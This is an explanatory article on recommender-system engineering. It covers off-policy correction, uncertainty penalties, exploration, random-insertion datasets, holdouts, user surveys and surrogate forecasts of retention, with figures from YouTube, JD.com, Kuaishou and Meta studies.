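Large weights are a problem in training as well as in evaluation, because a few lucky clicks on rarely shown videos can dominate the result. YouTube capped the weights at $e^3$, or about 20. In the woodworking example, a cap of 20 would cut the standard error of the estimated like rate from 3 percentage points to 0.7. But the estimate would fall from 11.8% to 3.4%, because each woodworking like would count for 20 instead of 90.1. A cap therefore reduces random error but adds systematic error. When rewards can't be negative, the systematic error always understates the value of rarely shown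 items, so the new policy moves towards them more slowly and stays closer to the old one.

Live tests support the need for a cap, since watch time fell by 0.52% when the team raised it from about 20 to about 148. The team suspects that the policy had overfitted to a few logged choices that happened to earn high rewards, a problem related to maximisation bias.

The correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently nominated videos. It raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, with no significant change in viewing time. The adjustment for lists then raised viewing time by 0.85% and reduced views by 0.16%. In a separate test, the team added some randomness to the recommendations of 5% of users, which produced data on videos the old ranking would have left out. A model trained partly on these users' reactions raised viewing time by 0.07%, a small but significant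 gain. The team had ruled out choosing videos entirely at random because it would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations.

A more recent study shows how much the estimated logging probabilities matter. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a similar recommender on a public music dataset with five billion interactions. They estimated one policy's reward per listening session in three ways. Weighting gave 1.47, a model of user feedback gave 0.54 and the doubly robust combination of the two gave 0.63. The logged sessions averaged 0.59.

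All three methods ranked this policy above the two alternatives, but their estimates differ on whether it improves on the old system. The weighting figure is hard to believe, because the same method gave 1.31 to a policy that had only learned to imitate the logs, more than twice what the logs earned. Matveev and colleagues attribute this to the cap and their imperfect estimate of the logging policy. Because rewards here are never negative, a cap can only lower the estimate, so the estimated probabilities are the more likely cause. The study was entirely offline, so it can't show which of the three figures was closest.

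### A direct test of a reward model's reach

Off-policy evaluation compares two policies but doesn't test whether the reward model is accurate for the recommendations the new policy is moving toward. Researchers at the Chinese online retailer JD.com tested this in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (June 2026) and used the result to build a training method called AdaGRPO. Their reward model was the click predictor from JD.com's production ranker.

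For each user in a held-out set, the policy generated 50 or 128 products. The researchers ranked them first by the policy's own probabilities and then by the reward model's scores, and compared the two ranks of the product the user later chose. A move from 20th to 12th, for example, counted as an improvement of eight ranks. On average, the reward model improved the product's position by 0.48 ranks with 50 candidates and worsened it by 0.28 with 128. The researchers attribute the decline to exposure bias, since a larger pool includes more products of kinds that rarely appear in the logs. However, both averages are so close to zero that the change of sign is weak evidence for that explanation.

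They then looked for cases where the reward model helped, using two checks. With 50 candidates, they work as follows:

- *The policy is unsure.* The product the user chose is not among the policy's own top 16.
- *The reward model can tell the difference.* It ranks the chosen product in its top 16, and it puts five distractors, which are products generated for other users, all below 45th place.

The table shows the average number of ranks gained. The last column shows the average gain expected if the candidates were shuffled at random, calculated from the published average positions.

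| Cases | Candidates | Share of all cases | Gain from the reward model | Gain from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 100% | +0.48 | −10 |
| All | 128 | 100% | −0.28 | −29 |
| Policy unsure | 50 | 42.2% | +11.41 | +5 |
| Policy unsure | 128 | 33.9% | +30.77 | +13 |
| Both checks passed | 50 | 11.6% | +23.24 | +22 |
| Both checks passed | 128 | 13.4% | +59.93 | +56 |

When the policy is unsure, the chosen product is by definition far down its list, so even a shuffle tends to move it up. The reward model still does more than twice as well as a shuffle. The larger gains in the last two rows mean much less, because the second check only accepts cases where the reward model puts the right product near the top, which guarantees a large gain. A random order that happened to pass that part of the check would score nearly as well.

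The share of cases is more informative, because a random scorer would almost never put all five distractors near the bottom. The reward model passed the second check in roughly a quarter to two fifths of the cases where the policy was unsure. The distractors are easy to reject, though. For someone shopping for a phone case, they might be dog food and a garden hose. Passing therefore doesn't show that the reward model can judge correctly between the phone cases that the policy is moving towards.

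AdaGRPO uses the checks to decide when the reward may influence training. For each case $i$, the training objective is

$$L_i = L_i^{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\alpha_i\,L_i^{\text{reward}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward and $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the case passes both checks and 0 otherwise. The policy learns from every case by imitating what the user chose, but it learns from the reward model only where the policy needs help and the reward model seems able to give it. The rule also avoids a weakness of GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within a group. When all the candidates have nearly the same score, that division turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages, and those differences may be noise.

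The researchers trained on about 175,000 user histories from one week and tested on the following two weeks.

| Policy at the end of training | Hit rate in the top ten | Codes that match no product |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Reward only | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Reward and imitation in a fixed mix | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| First check only | 11.48% | 0.31% |
| Both checks | 11.63% | 0.27% |

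With the reward alone, the predicted click score of the top ten rose from 0.198 to 0.216 while accuracy fell, as in the experiments with SASRec. The first check gives most of the improvement over the fixed mix, and the second, which tests the reward model, adds a little. The paper reports a hit rate of 12.18% at the best point during training, but picking the best of many points overstates the result.

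AdaGRPO's gains are smaller when the results are broken down by difficulty. The researchers divided the test cases into five equal groups and compared AdaGRPO with the fixed mix in each. The gains were largest in the third and fourth groups, at 0.17 percentage points, and the easiest group lost 0.15. The average gain over the five groups is about 0.05 points, while the overall comparison shows 0.57. The researchers do not explain the difference, so the size of the offline gain is uncertain.

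In live use, AdaGRPO produced the significant engagement gains described earlier, while the fixed mix did not. Time spent also rose by 0.23%. Users clicked on products from 0.28% more categories, compared with a 0.16% increase under the fixed mix, so AdaGRPO did not seem to narrow what they saw.

Both checks require a record of what the user chose next, so they can guide training but can't detect when a live feed shows something the reward model can't score reliably. The record of users' choices is also subject to exposure bias. The researchers used only one week of data, partly because standard reinforcement learning on a larger set led to reward hacking and a sharp fall in accuracy. They have not yet shown that the checks would prevent this over longer training.

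### Engagement in the logs and value to the user

Off-policy evaluation can estimate only outcomes recorded in the logs, so using watch time as the reward does not reduce the gap between watch time and value to users. AdaGRPO's checks have the same limit because they treat a reward model as reliable when it agrees with users' clicks or purchases.

The estimator also assumes that users react to an item in the same way whichever policy shows it. That is reasonable on the first day of a new ranking. After six months, people may have grown bored with a topic such as woodworking or become attached to it, and creators may have started making clips to suit the ranking. The old logs predate those changes, so reweighting them cannot correct for the changes.

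The formula also works with rewards other than engagement. If the platform asks some users whether a clip was worth their time, it can weight their answers in the same way as likes. But answers are scarce, and weighting reduces their effective number further. Suppose the platform has logged ten million impressions and one in 1,000 comes with a yes-or-no answer. With the weights in the woodworking example, those 10,000 answers would give about as much precision as 123 unweighted ones, and the estimated share of "yes" answers would have a standard error of up to 4.5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect most of the changes in user value that a platform might want to know about before a launch.

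## Uncertainty estimates as a warning and as a penalty

Off-policy evaluation gives one estimate for a whole policy and can't evaluate items that nobody has seen. Engineers can also estimate how far off each prediction might be, and a ranker can use that estimate before it shows the item to anyone.

### Three ways to tell that a model is guessing

The most common method is an *ensemble*. Engineers train several copies of the reward model from different random starting points, sometimes on different random parts of the logs, and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the uncertainty estimate. The predictions are close together when the logs hold many similar cases and spread out when they hold few, because each copy then fills the gap differently. *Calibration Matters* used two copies this way to correct click rates in advertising.

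A second method starts with a range of plausible values for each of the model's parameters and lets the logs narrow it. The uncertainty that remains in a prediction is its *posterior variance*. For a linear model it has an exact formula,

$$\sigma^2(x) = s^2\, x^\top (X^\top X + \rho I)^{-1} x$$

where $x$ describes the user and item, $X$ holds the descriptions of all logged cases, $s$ is the noise in a single reaction and $\rho$ sets how narrow the starting range was. If the model has just one parameter per clip, the formula reduces to $s^2/(n+\rho)$ for a clip with $n$ views. Take $s=0.3$, which suits a like rate of about 10%, and $\rho=1$. The standard deviation is 30 percentage points before anyone has seen the clip, 10 points after 8 views and 3 points after 99. Large neural networks have no exact formula, so engineers approximate the variance or go back to ensembles.

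Zhang and Liu (2024), in *ROLeR*, measure uncertainty by distance instead of the spread of an ensemble's predictions. They find the logged users most similar to a given user and predict that user's reaction to a video by averaging those neighbours' reactions. The average distance to the neighbours is the uncertainty. They argue that an ensemble's spread is unreliable when its models are inaccurate, because the spread comes from the same models whose predictions are in doubt.

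### Five models with the same mistake

Suppose the app that showed woodworking clips only to hobbyists, 12% of whom pressed like, has logged 10,000 such views. Other users would press like 2% of the time, but the logs contain none of their views, and the model predicts from the clip alone. An engineer trains five copies, each on a different random sample of the logs, and they predict 11.6%, 11.9%, 12.0%, 12.1% and 12.4%, a standard deviation of 0.3 points. For other users, these predictions are on average 10 points too high, an error more than thirty times the standard deviation.

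A Bayesian model with the same inputs would do no better, because 10,000 views leave almost no variance. It can do better if engineers let it represent the difference between the two groups. Suppose it has one parameter for woodworking clips and another that applies only when the viewer is a hobbyist. Every logged view of a woodworking clip involves both parameters, so the logs determine their sum but not their separate values. The variance of the prediction for everyone else then stays at half its starting value, however many hobbyists watch. With *ROLeR*'s method, a non-hobbyist's neighbours are also non-hobbyists. The distance to them is small, so it gives no warning, although an engineer could notice that none of them has ever watched a woodworking clip.

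The variance also leaves out errors the model cannot represent. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to 30 minutes of viewing, suppose the platform has 10,000 reports of value with a noise of 10. At 120 minutes, the line predicts a value of 76.9 with a standard deviation of about 1.2, but the true value is −60. The calculation assumes a straight-line relationship, so the standard deviation reflects only uncertainty about which straight line is correct.

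All three estimates concern the prediction gap and give no warning of a value gap.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

*Pessimism* uses the uncertainty as a penalty. The ranker, or the training algorithm, maximises

$$\tilde r(u,i) = \hat r(u,i) - \lambda\,\sigma(u,i)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\sigma$ its estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Buckman (2021), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, states the general principle as choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world, and shows that this can work even when the data are not informative about every policy.

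Cief and colleagues explain why with two lists of items. Everything on the first list has a click rate of 100% but has been shown once, and everything on the second has a click rate of 50% over a thousand showings. One of their lower bounds for an item with $n$ showings is

$$L = \frac{\text{clicks}}{n} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the true rate is below the bound. With $\delta$ at 5%, the first list's items get −0.22 and the second list's get 0.46, so the pessimistic ranker picks the second. A bad item can win only if the good items have low bounds too, and that is unlikely when the old policy was decent, because it will have shown the good items often.

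Cief and colleagues report that Bayesian lower bounds had already robustly improved single recommendations, and they extend these bounds to lists. They assume that a user reads down a list until something appeals. If three items have lower bounds of 20%, 10% and 10%, the chance of a click somewhere on the list is at least $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 35%. The platform therefore needs one bound per item instead of one per possible list. On four ranking datasets, their method outperformed importance weighting and methods that ignore uncertainty. However, it treats an item as equally appealing whatever surrounds it, so it gives no warning about a long run of football clips.

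The benefit should be largest when the old policy was barely random, the logs are short and the catalogue is large, because each of these leaves many items with few views. A large catalogue also makes $\lambda$ harder to set. In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 posts had noise of 0.5 and half had noise of 2. The top post in the noisier half had a prediction of 6.8 and was worth 1.4, while the top post in the other half had a prediction of 3.4 and was worth 2.7. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 2.8 and 2.4, so the worse post still ranks higher. The penalty has to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations before the better post ranks first, and this threshold rises with the size of the pool.

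Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Value Penalized Q-Learning for Recommender Systems*, ran into this problem with shops whose catalogues can hold more than 10,000 products. Their system learns a *Q-value*, the total future reward that should follow from a recommendation, counting 1 for a purchase and 0.2 for a click, with later rewards discounted. Its training repeatedly takes the highest Q-value over all products, most of which the logs never paired with that user, so overestimates feed back into the next round. Among 10,000 equally uncertain products, the highest prediction lies about 3.8 standard deviations above the average. A subtracted penalty big enough to cancel that can push values below zero and destabilise training. They therefore multiply each value by

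$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda\,\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across an ensemble. With their setting of $\lambda = 20$, a Q-value of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.05 falls to 1.0, and a Q-value of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01 falls only to 1.25.

They added this to three existing recommenders and tested them on two shopping datasets, Retailrocket and Yoochoose. The table shows the change in the sum of eight accuracy measures compared with the plain recommender.

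| Added to the recommender | Caser | NextItNet | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, no penalty | +5.1% | +2.6% | +4.4% |
| Ensemble, subtracted penalty | +4.9% | +2.9% | +4.4% |
| Ensemble, multiplied penalty | +6.7% | +6.6% | +9.4% |

Subtracting the uncertainty added almost nothing to what the ensemble achieved without a penalty. The multiplied penalty clearly helped, but these gains come from a system that uses Q-values cautiously. It still learns by imitating users' logged choices, and the Q-values only decide how much weight each choice gets. Recommending the products with the highest Q-values directly gave the worst accuracy of the four variants compared. The penalty strength $\lambda$ also needs tuning, because a very small value removes the protection and a very large one makes the system ignore future rewards.

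### A penalty that favours what is already popular

Uncertainty is lowest for the items that the old policy showed most, so a penalty on uncertainty pushes the new policy towards them. The next set of logs will then contain even more of them. Sociologists call this the *Matthew effect*, in which the rich get richer. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether this hurts users.

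They first analysed real behaviour in two datasets. One covers a month of use by 27,285 people on Kuaishou, with 322 million interactions. The other holds 1.09 billion listening events by 120,322 users of the music site Last.fm. For each person and day, they divided the number of views by the number of different videos or categories. Someone who watches 20 times, covering five videos in three categories, has a repeat rate of 4 for videos and 6.7 for categories. They then checked how likely the person was to come back the next day. Because heavy users both return and repeat more, the researchers compared people only within groups that watched or listened a similar amount. In nearly all groups, the more repetitive the day, the less likely the person was to return.

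This is a correlation. Somebody losing interest in an app may fall back on a few familiar subjects before leaving, so boredom could be causing the repetition. The Last.fm data record what people played, whether or not a recommender suggested it. Next-day return is still a measure of engagement.

To test the penalty, the researchers trained a *world model*, a reward model that stands in for users so that a policy can train without them. They subtracted the model's uncertainty from the reward and varied the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. As the penalty grew, the reward per video rose because the policy kept to videos whose rewards the model could predict well. The share of recommendations from the dominant categories, the most popular ones that together cover 80% of the training items, also rose.

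Their correction adds a bonus for variety in the logs:

$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda_1 P_U + \lambda_2 P_E, \qquad P_E = H\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\big) - \log |A|$$

Here $P_U$ is the uncertainty, $s$ is the user's current situation, $|A|$ is the number of items and $H$ is the *entropy* of the logging policy, which is high when the policy spread its choices evenly over many items and low when it nearly always chose the same one. To estimate the entropy, the researchers take the user's last few recommendations, search all users' logs for the same items in any order, and count what came next. If four videos followed equally often, the entropy is 1.39, but if one of them followed 97% of the time and the others 1% each, it is 0.17.

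The bonus depends on the situation and not on the item, so it can't make one video score higher than another by itself. It works because reinforcement learning counts future rewards, so the policy learns to choose videos that lead to situations where the logs are varied. In those situations the logs also give the reward model the most evidence about different choices. The correction therefore steers the policy towards variety within the training range and does not extend that range.

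The researchers tested the result on simulated users built from unusually complete data. In KuaiRec, 1,411 people had watched almost all of 3,327 videos, so the simulator could look up their real viewing times. For KuaiRand, Kuaishou had inserted videos at random into people's feeds, and the researchers used people's reactions to those videos to estimate their reactions to the rest. A simulated user leaves when a category repeats within a window of four recommendations, or after 30 videos.

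| Training | KuaiRec: total reward | Reward per video | Videos before leaving | Share from dominant categories | KuaiRand: total reward | Videos before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 | 36% | 10.9 | 25.3 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 | 48% | 10.9 | 25.0 |
| Uncertainty penalty and entropy bonus | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 38% | 11.9 | 27.6 |

On KuaiRec, the uncertainty penalty raised the reward per video by 16% and shortened visits by 18%. Total reward fell as a result, but by less than the spread in the results. On KuaiRand, the penalty made no difference to the total. The entropy bonus gave a gain of 70% over no penalty on KuaiRec and 8% on KuaiRand.

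The simulated users are programmed to leave when recommendations become repetitive, so the experiment measures how well a policy avoids repetition, not how much real people mind it. Other methods did better than Gao and colleagues' when the rule's window covered a single recommendation, but theirs was best when it covered more than three. They also chose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the same simulators, and the best $\lambda_2$ was 5 on KuaiRec and 0.05 on KuaiRand, so a platform would have little idea in advance how large a bonus to use.

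Zhang and Liu later used the same simulators to test how much of the remaining shortfall came from wrong rewards. On KuaiRec, a policy trained directly on the true rewards scored 36.7. The entropy method scored 24.4 after they improved how it represents a user's history, and their own method, which takes rewards and uncertainty from similar users, scored 33.2. Their policy drew 44% of its videos from the dominant categories, compared with 38% for the entropy method, and still scored higher. On KuaiRand, neighbour-based rewards scored 12.7 with the old uncertainty penalty and 13.5 with the distance penalty, a difference within the spread of the results. Most of the progress seems to have come from better reward predictions, and less from a better measure of uncertainty.

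### Staying close, staying certain or trying things out

Engineers can also limit how far the new policy moves from the old one, for example with a penalty on the KL divergence. This restricts items by how often the old policy chose them, whereas pessimism restricts them by how uncertain the model's predictions for them are. Suppose a clip filled 1% of 100,000 slots and 12% of its 1,000 viewers liked it. The standard error of that rate is only one percentage point, so a pessimistic ranker can promote the clip freely. A divergence penalty would penalise that promotion heavily, because raising the clip from 1% to 50% of slots produces a divergence of 1.61 nats. The penalty requires an estimate of what the old policy would have done, which is hard with a large catalogue, but it doesn't rely on the model's estimate of its own errors. It would therefore have restrained the promotion of woodworking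 clips even though the five copies agreed.

Gao and colleagues tested several methods that keep the policy close to the logs, and these performed badly. One of them, BCQ, excludes choices that are improbable given the logs. Its simulated visits lasted three videos on KuaiRec and two on KuaiRand, where nearly every recommendation came from a dominant category. The researchers attribute the poor results more to sparse data than to staying close to the logs, because these methods learn directly from logged sequences without a world model to practise on. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of staying close.

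Pessimism and limits on distance both leave the training range unchanged. *Exploration* widens it by showing people items whose appeal is uncertain and recording what they do. The usual rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction instead of subtracting it. Cief and colleagues explain the change of sign by the chance to learn. Optimism is reasonable for a system that gets feedback from its own choices, because it can correct an overestimate, but a policy trained once on old logs gets no such feedback.

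Suppose clip A has a like rate of 10% after 10,000 views, with a standard error of 0.3 points, and clip B has one like from 10 views, with a standard error of about 9.5 points. Subtracting one standard error gives 9.7% for A and 0.5% for B, so the pessimistic ranker shows A. B gets no more views, and its score never changes. Adding one standard error gives 10.3% and 19.5%, so the optimistic ranker shows B. If B's true rate is 2%, giving it another 90 views loses about seven likes compared with showing A, and the ranker then drops B. If the true rate is 15%, the platform gains five likes per hundred views for as long as B stays fresh.

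Kuaishou inserted 1.19 million random recommendations into the feeds of 27,285 people, about 43 each. The burden on each person was small, since together they logged 322 million interactions in a month. But the insertions covered only 7,583 videos, while the same people had interacted with 32 million, so a platform can explore only a small fraction of its catalogue. Exploration also gives a worse experience to the users who see the bad clips.

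Exploring changes in viewing habits takes much longer and carries more risk than exploring single items or lists. Testing a list of fifteen football clips takes one visit. To learn what two hours a day does to people who now watch for half an hour, a platform would have to raise their viewing for months, and the trial could cause the harm it was meant to measure. For habits, staying near the known range may be the only defensible option, even though the platform would not learn what happens beyond it.

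### World models and generated recommendations since 2025

Recent work has mostly looked for better uncertainty estimates. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), from Kuaishou and a university in Chengdu, replaced the ensemble with a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a predicted reward remains. Repeating this from different noise gives several predictions for the same user and item. Their average serves as the reward and their variance as the penalty. Only one model needs training, but it learns from the same logs as an ensemble would, so five predictions for woodworking clips can cluster around 12%, just as those of the five copies in the ensemble did.

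They kept the entropy bonus and added a second one, computed from items picked at random from the whole visit instead of from the last few. Only the first bonus counts at the start of a visit, and after a few recommendations the two count about equally.

| Policy | Coat (shopping) | Yahoo (music) | KuaiRand (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty and entropy bonus | 71.4 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
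| *ROLeR* | 76.2 | 68.4 | 13.5 |
| Diffusion model with two bonuses | 78.2 | 69.2 | 14.1 |
| Trained on the simulator's true rewards | 80.1 | 68.9 | 14.4 |

The last row comes from Zhang and Liu, who treat it as a ceiling. The newest method scores slightly above it on Yahoo, which is possible only because results vary by two or three points between measurements, so these simulators can hardly separate the best methods any more. When Shu and colleagues removed parts of their system, the bonuses mattered most on KuaiRand, where repetition makes simulated users leave, and the diffusion model mattered most on Coat, where visits always run to the full 30 items. They judged the system by reward and visit length, which don't show whether the variance was high when the prediction was wrong. An engineer would need to know that before using the variance as a warning.

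*Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of uncertainty, the policy's confidence in its own recommendations. The policy is a language model that writes a code for each product it recommends, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that code. The reward is 1 for the product that the user chose next, and the wrong products share a penalty of −1 in proportion to their probabilities. If three wrong products have probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, they receive −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1. This penalises the policy most for the wrong products it was most confident in. It isn't pessimism, because the reward comes from the logs and not from a reward model whose estimates could be uncertain.

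The method also gives more weight to users whose next product ranks low among the model's 16 candidates. Without that weighting, the model became overconfident on easy cases, and the number of different valid products among the candidates shrank during training. On Amazon's office products, the hit rate was 15.6% after imitation learning, 14.9% with an ordinary exact-match reward, and 15.2% with the confidence-weighted penalty alone. Adding the weighting for difficult cases raised it to 15.8%, and a third component raised it to 16.0%.

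That third component trains the model to attach a confidence score to each recommendation. Withholding recommendations from the users with the lowest scores steadily raised accuracy among the rest, and cutting low-scoring products off the end of a list raised the share of correct ones. A feed could use the score to show fewer posts or to fall back on accounts the user follows. But the training only teaches the model to score the right product above the wrong ones, because the researchers consider absolute calibration less meaningful when true click rates are so low. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right, and the choices the model learns from are still subject to exposure bias.

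## Checking a live feed against measures it was not trained on

An uncertainty estimate can flag an unreliable prediction of watch time, but no test that uses engagement logs alone can detect that the watch time itself is worth little to the user. Suppose two people each watch forty minutes of cookery clips every night. One looks forward to it, and the other wishes every morning that she had gone to bed earlier. If they tap and swipe alike, their logs are identical, so any statistic that a platform computes from the logs is the same for both. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives this as the reason many platforms also run surveys.

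Some logged actions, such as reporting a post or pressing "not interested", express a user's judgement more directly than others. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of academics and staff from seven platforms, who often found that these actions agree well with survey answers. But few people use these signals. In a 2022 Facebook analysis, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

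### Random videos in an ordinary feed

A platform can give a small share of its slots to items picked at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kuaishou produced the random data behind some of the simulators in the last section. Each time the recommender built a list for one of more than 200,000 selected users, there was a fixed probability that the system would replace one video in the list with one drawn from a pool of 7,583. Kuaishou ran the experiment for about two weeks in spring 2022 without telling the users, and recorded 12 kinds of reaction.

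Because the ranking did not affect these choices, an engineer can sort the random impressions by predicted reward afterwards and compare predictions with reactions at every level of predicted reward. Suppose a reward model predicts a 12% like rate for the videos it scores highest, and the true rate is 9%. The table shows how precisely Kuaishou's 1.19 million insertions would measure that 9%.

| Predictions under test | Random impressions | Standard error of the like rate |
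|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | about 11,900 | 0.3 points |
| Top 0.1% | about 1,190 | 0.8 points |
| Each user's single best video in the pool | about 156 | 2.3 points |

The three-point overestimate is obvious in the first row but could be chance in the last. Random traffic is therefore sparsest where the optimiser makes most of its selections.

Inserting random clips also tests only single items, so it doesn't show how people respond to forty football clips in a row. Kuaishou filtered adverts and other spam out of the pool, so the check doesn't cover them. Gao and colleagues kept only the 27,285 people who saw at least ten random videos. These are mostly heavy users, because each list had a fixed chance of including a random video.

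Kuaishou keeps secret how often it inserted random clips, for commercial reasons, but they were a tiny part of what these users saw. The recorded reactions are still clicks and viewing times, so random slots can reveal errors in predicting those reactions, but not whether the reactions reflect what users value.

### Keeping some users on an older ranking

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group of users that a platform keeps on an older ranking, or on one without certain features, while everyone else gets the new version. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically decide on a launch after one or two weeks of testing but use holdouts to judge a team's work over six to twelve months. A result from the shorter test can reverse over the longer period.

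Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. The most important of these terms penalised clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. After a month this group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had passed that of the holdout group. In a 2021 post about its recommendation system, YouTube put the eventual gain from demoting such videos at 0.5% over two and a half months.

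In both cases a two-week test would probably have favoured the wrong ranking, even for a company that cared only about activity. The Facebook evidence comes second-hand from leaked documents and a book, and Cunningham and colleagues do not give the size of the two-year fall. But it is still the clearest published evidence that a feed's first-month results can have the opposite sign to its long-term effect.

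A holdout normally compares the engagement of two groups, so it can reveal slow effects but not the gap between engagement and value. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. That figure doesn't show whether they missed something or were glad to have the time back. A holdout also misses harm that comes through creators, who make posts to suit the ranking that most people have. The holdout group sees those posts too, so if creators fill the platform with posts that game the ranking, both groups are affected and the comparison doesn't show the harm.

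A platform can also survey the holdout group about well-being, but the effects are usually small. Cunningham and colleagues put them below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. The number of answers needed in each group to detect an effect of $\delta$ standard deviations, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ this is about 6,300 answers. If a new feed harms a tenth of users by 0.1 standard deviations and leaves the rest unaffected, the average effect is 0.01, and detecting it takes about 157,000 answers per group. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare a new ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, that survey could reliably detect only effects above about 0.018, so it would probably have missed an average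 harm of 0.01.

### Asking users whether a video was worthwhile

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey about short videos. Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the user to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. It weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied.

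Meta used the answers to test its earlier rules for inferring people's interests. It then trained a small model to predict the answers, using the main ranker's engagement predictions as some of the inputs. In the table, precision is the share of flagged videos that users agreed were a match, and recall is the share of matching videos that the method flagged.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
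|---|---|---|---|
| Older rules | 59.5% | 48.3% | 45.4% |
| Model trained on survey answers | 71.5% | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| Calling every video a mismatch | about 61% | none flagged | 0% |

The last row follows from Meta's figures. Let $p$ be the share of surveyed videos that really matched. Meta's older rules missed $0.546p$ and wrongly flagged $0.486p$ as matches, so they were wrong on $1.03p$ of all surveyed videos. Their error rate was 40.5%, which makes $p$ about 39%, and the model's figures give the same answer. A rule that called every video a mismatch would have been right slightly more often than the older rules. The older rules were still somewhat informative, because 48% of the videos they flagged were matches, compared with 39% of all surveyed videos.

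The improvement suggests that much of the problem came from how Meta combined its signals, since the better model still relies on engagement predictions. Even so, more than a third of the videos it flags are not a match.

One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predicted and actual survey answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), collected almost 200,000 answers on a large platform in 18 countries. Separate groups rated whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. The researchers, who work at Meta, then calculated the *mutual information* between the answers about returning and each engagement signal, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was below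 0.15 for every signal, and they conclude that the answers and the signals are largely independent. That may be too strong, because for two normally distributed quantities, mutual information of 0.15 in natural units corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

Survey answers are scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou attaches the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" to about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views.

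The timing of the survey question also affects the answers. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so that the answer reflects real viewing. Suppose 60 out of 100 views last long enough and 45 of those viewers are satisfied, a rate of 75%. If a new ranking shows videos with more obvious faults, ten of the dissatisfied viewers may swipe away before the question appears. The rate would then rise to 90% although nobody is more satisfied. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by surveying people about skipped videos too.

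The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Several participants in the workshop had seen large differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A question chosen for its agreement with another measure is a poor independent check on that measure. Similarly, Li and colleagues validate Kuaishou's questionnaire by showing that satisfied users also engage more than usual. This is reassuring about the answers but gives little information about cases where satisfaction and engagement diverge.

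Finally, people can be satisfied with things that are false or bad for them. YouTube at one point began to promote videos that users rated among the best they had watched. According to a report carried by Arab News, YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow said in an interview that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things", including videos claiming that the moon landings never happened.

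### Forecasting retention from early signals

Nobody can wait two years before each launch, so analysts try to predict late outcomes from early ones, which they call *surrogate measures*. They take past users and fit a function $h(s)$, which gives the average later outcome, such as still using the app after three months, for people with early signals $s$. The signals might be visits, skips and survey answers from the first two weeks. They then run a two-week test of the new ranking and estimate its long-term effect as

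$$\hat\tau = \overline{h(S)}_{\text{new ranking}} - \overline{h(S)}_{\text{old ranking}}$$

The estimate is right if the new ranking affects the later outcome only through the signals in $s$, and if a given set of early signals leads to the same later outcome under the new ranking as it did for past users.

Facebook's group with fewer quality terms shows how this can go wrong. If people who are more active in one month are usually more likely to stay, a forecast based on activity would have predicted better retention from the first month's rise. Something activity did not capture, perhaps a growing distaste for clickbait, then worked in the opposite direction. The function $h$ is fitted to past behaviour, so it too has a training range, and a ranking unlike any in the historical data can take users outside it.

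Bakhshi and colleagues tested a forecast of whether someone would return the next day. Their baseline model used 28 days of past engagement, the user's activity that day, the content and demographic data. They then added one survey answer at a time to the model.

| Early signals | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
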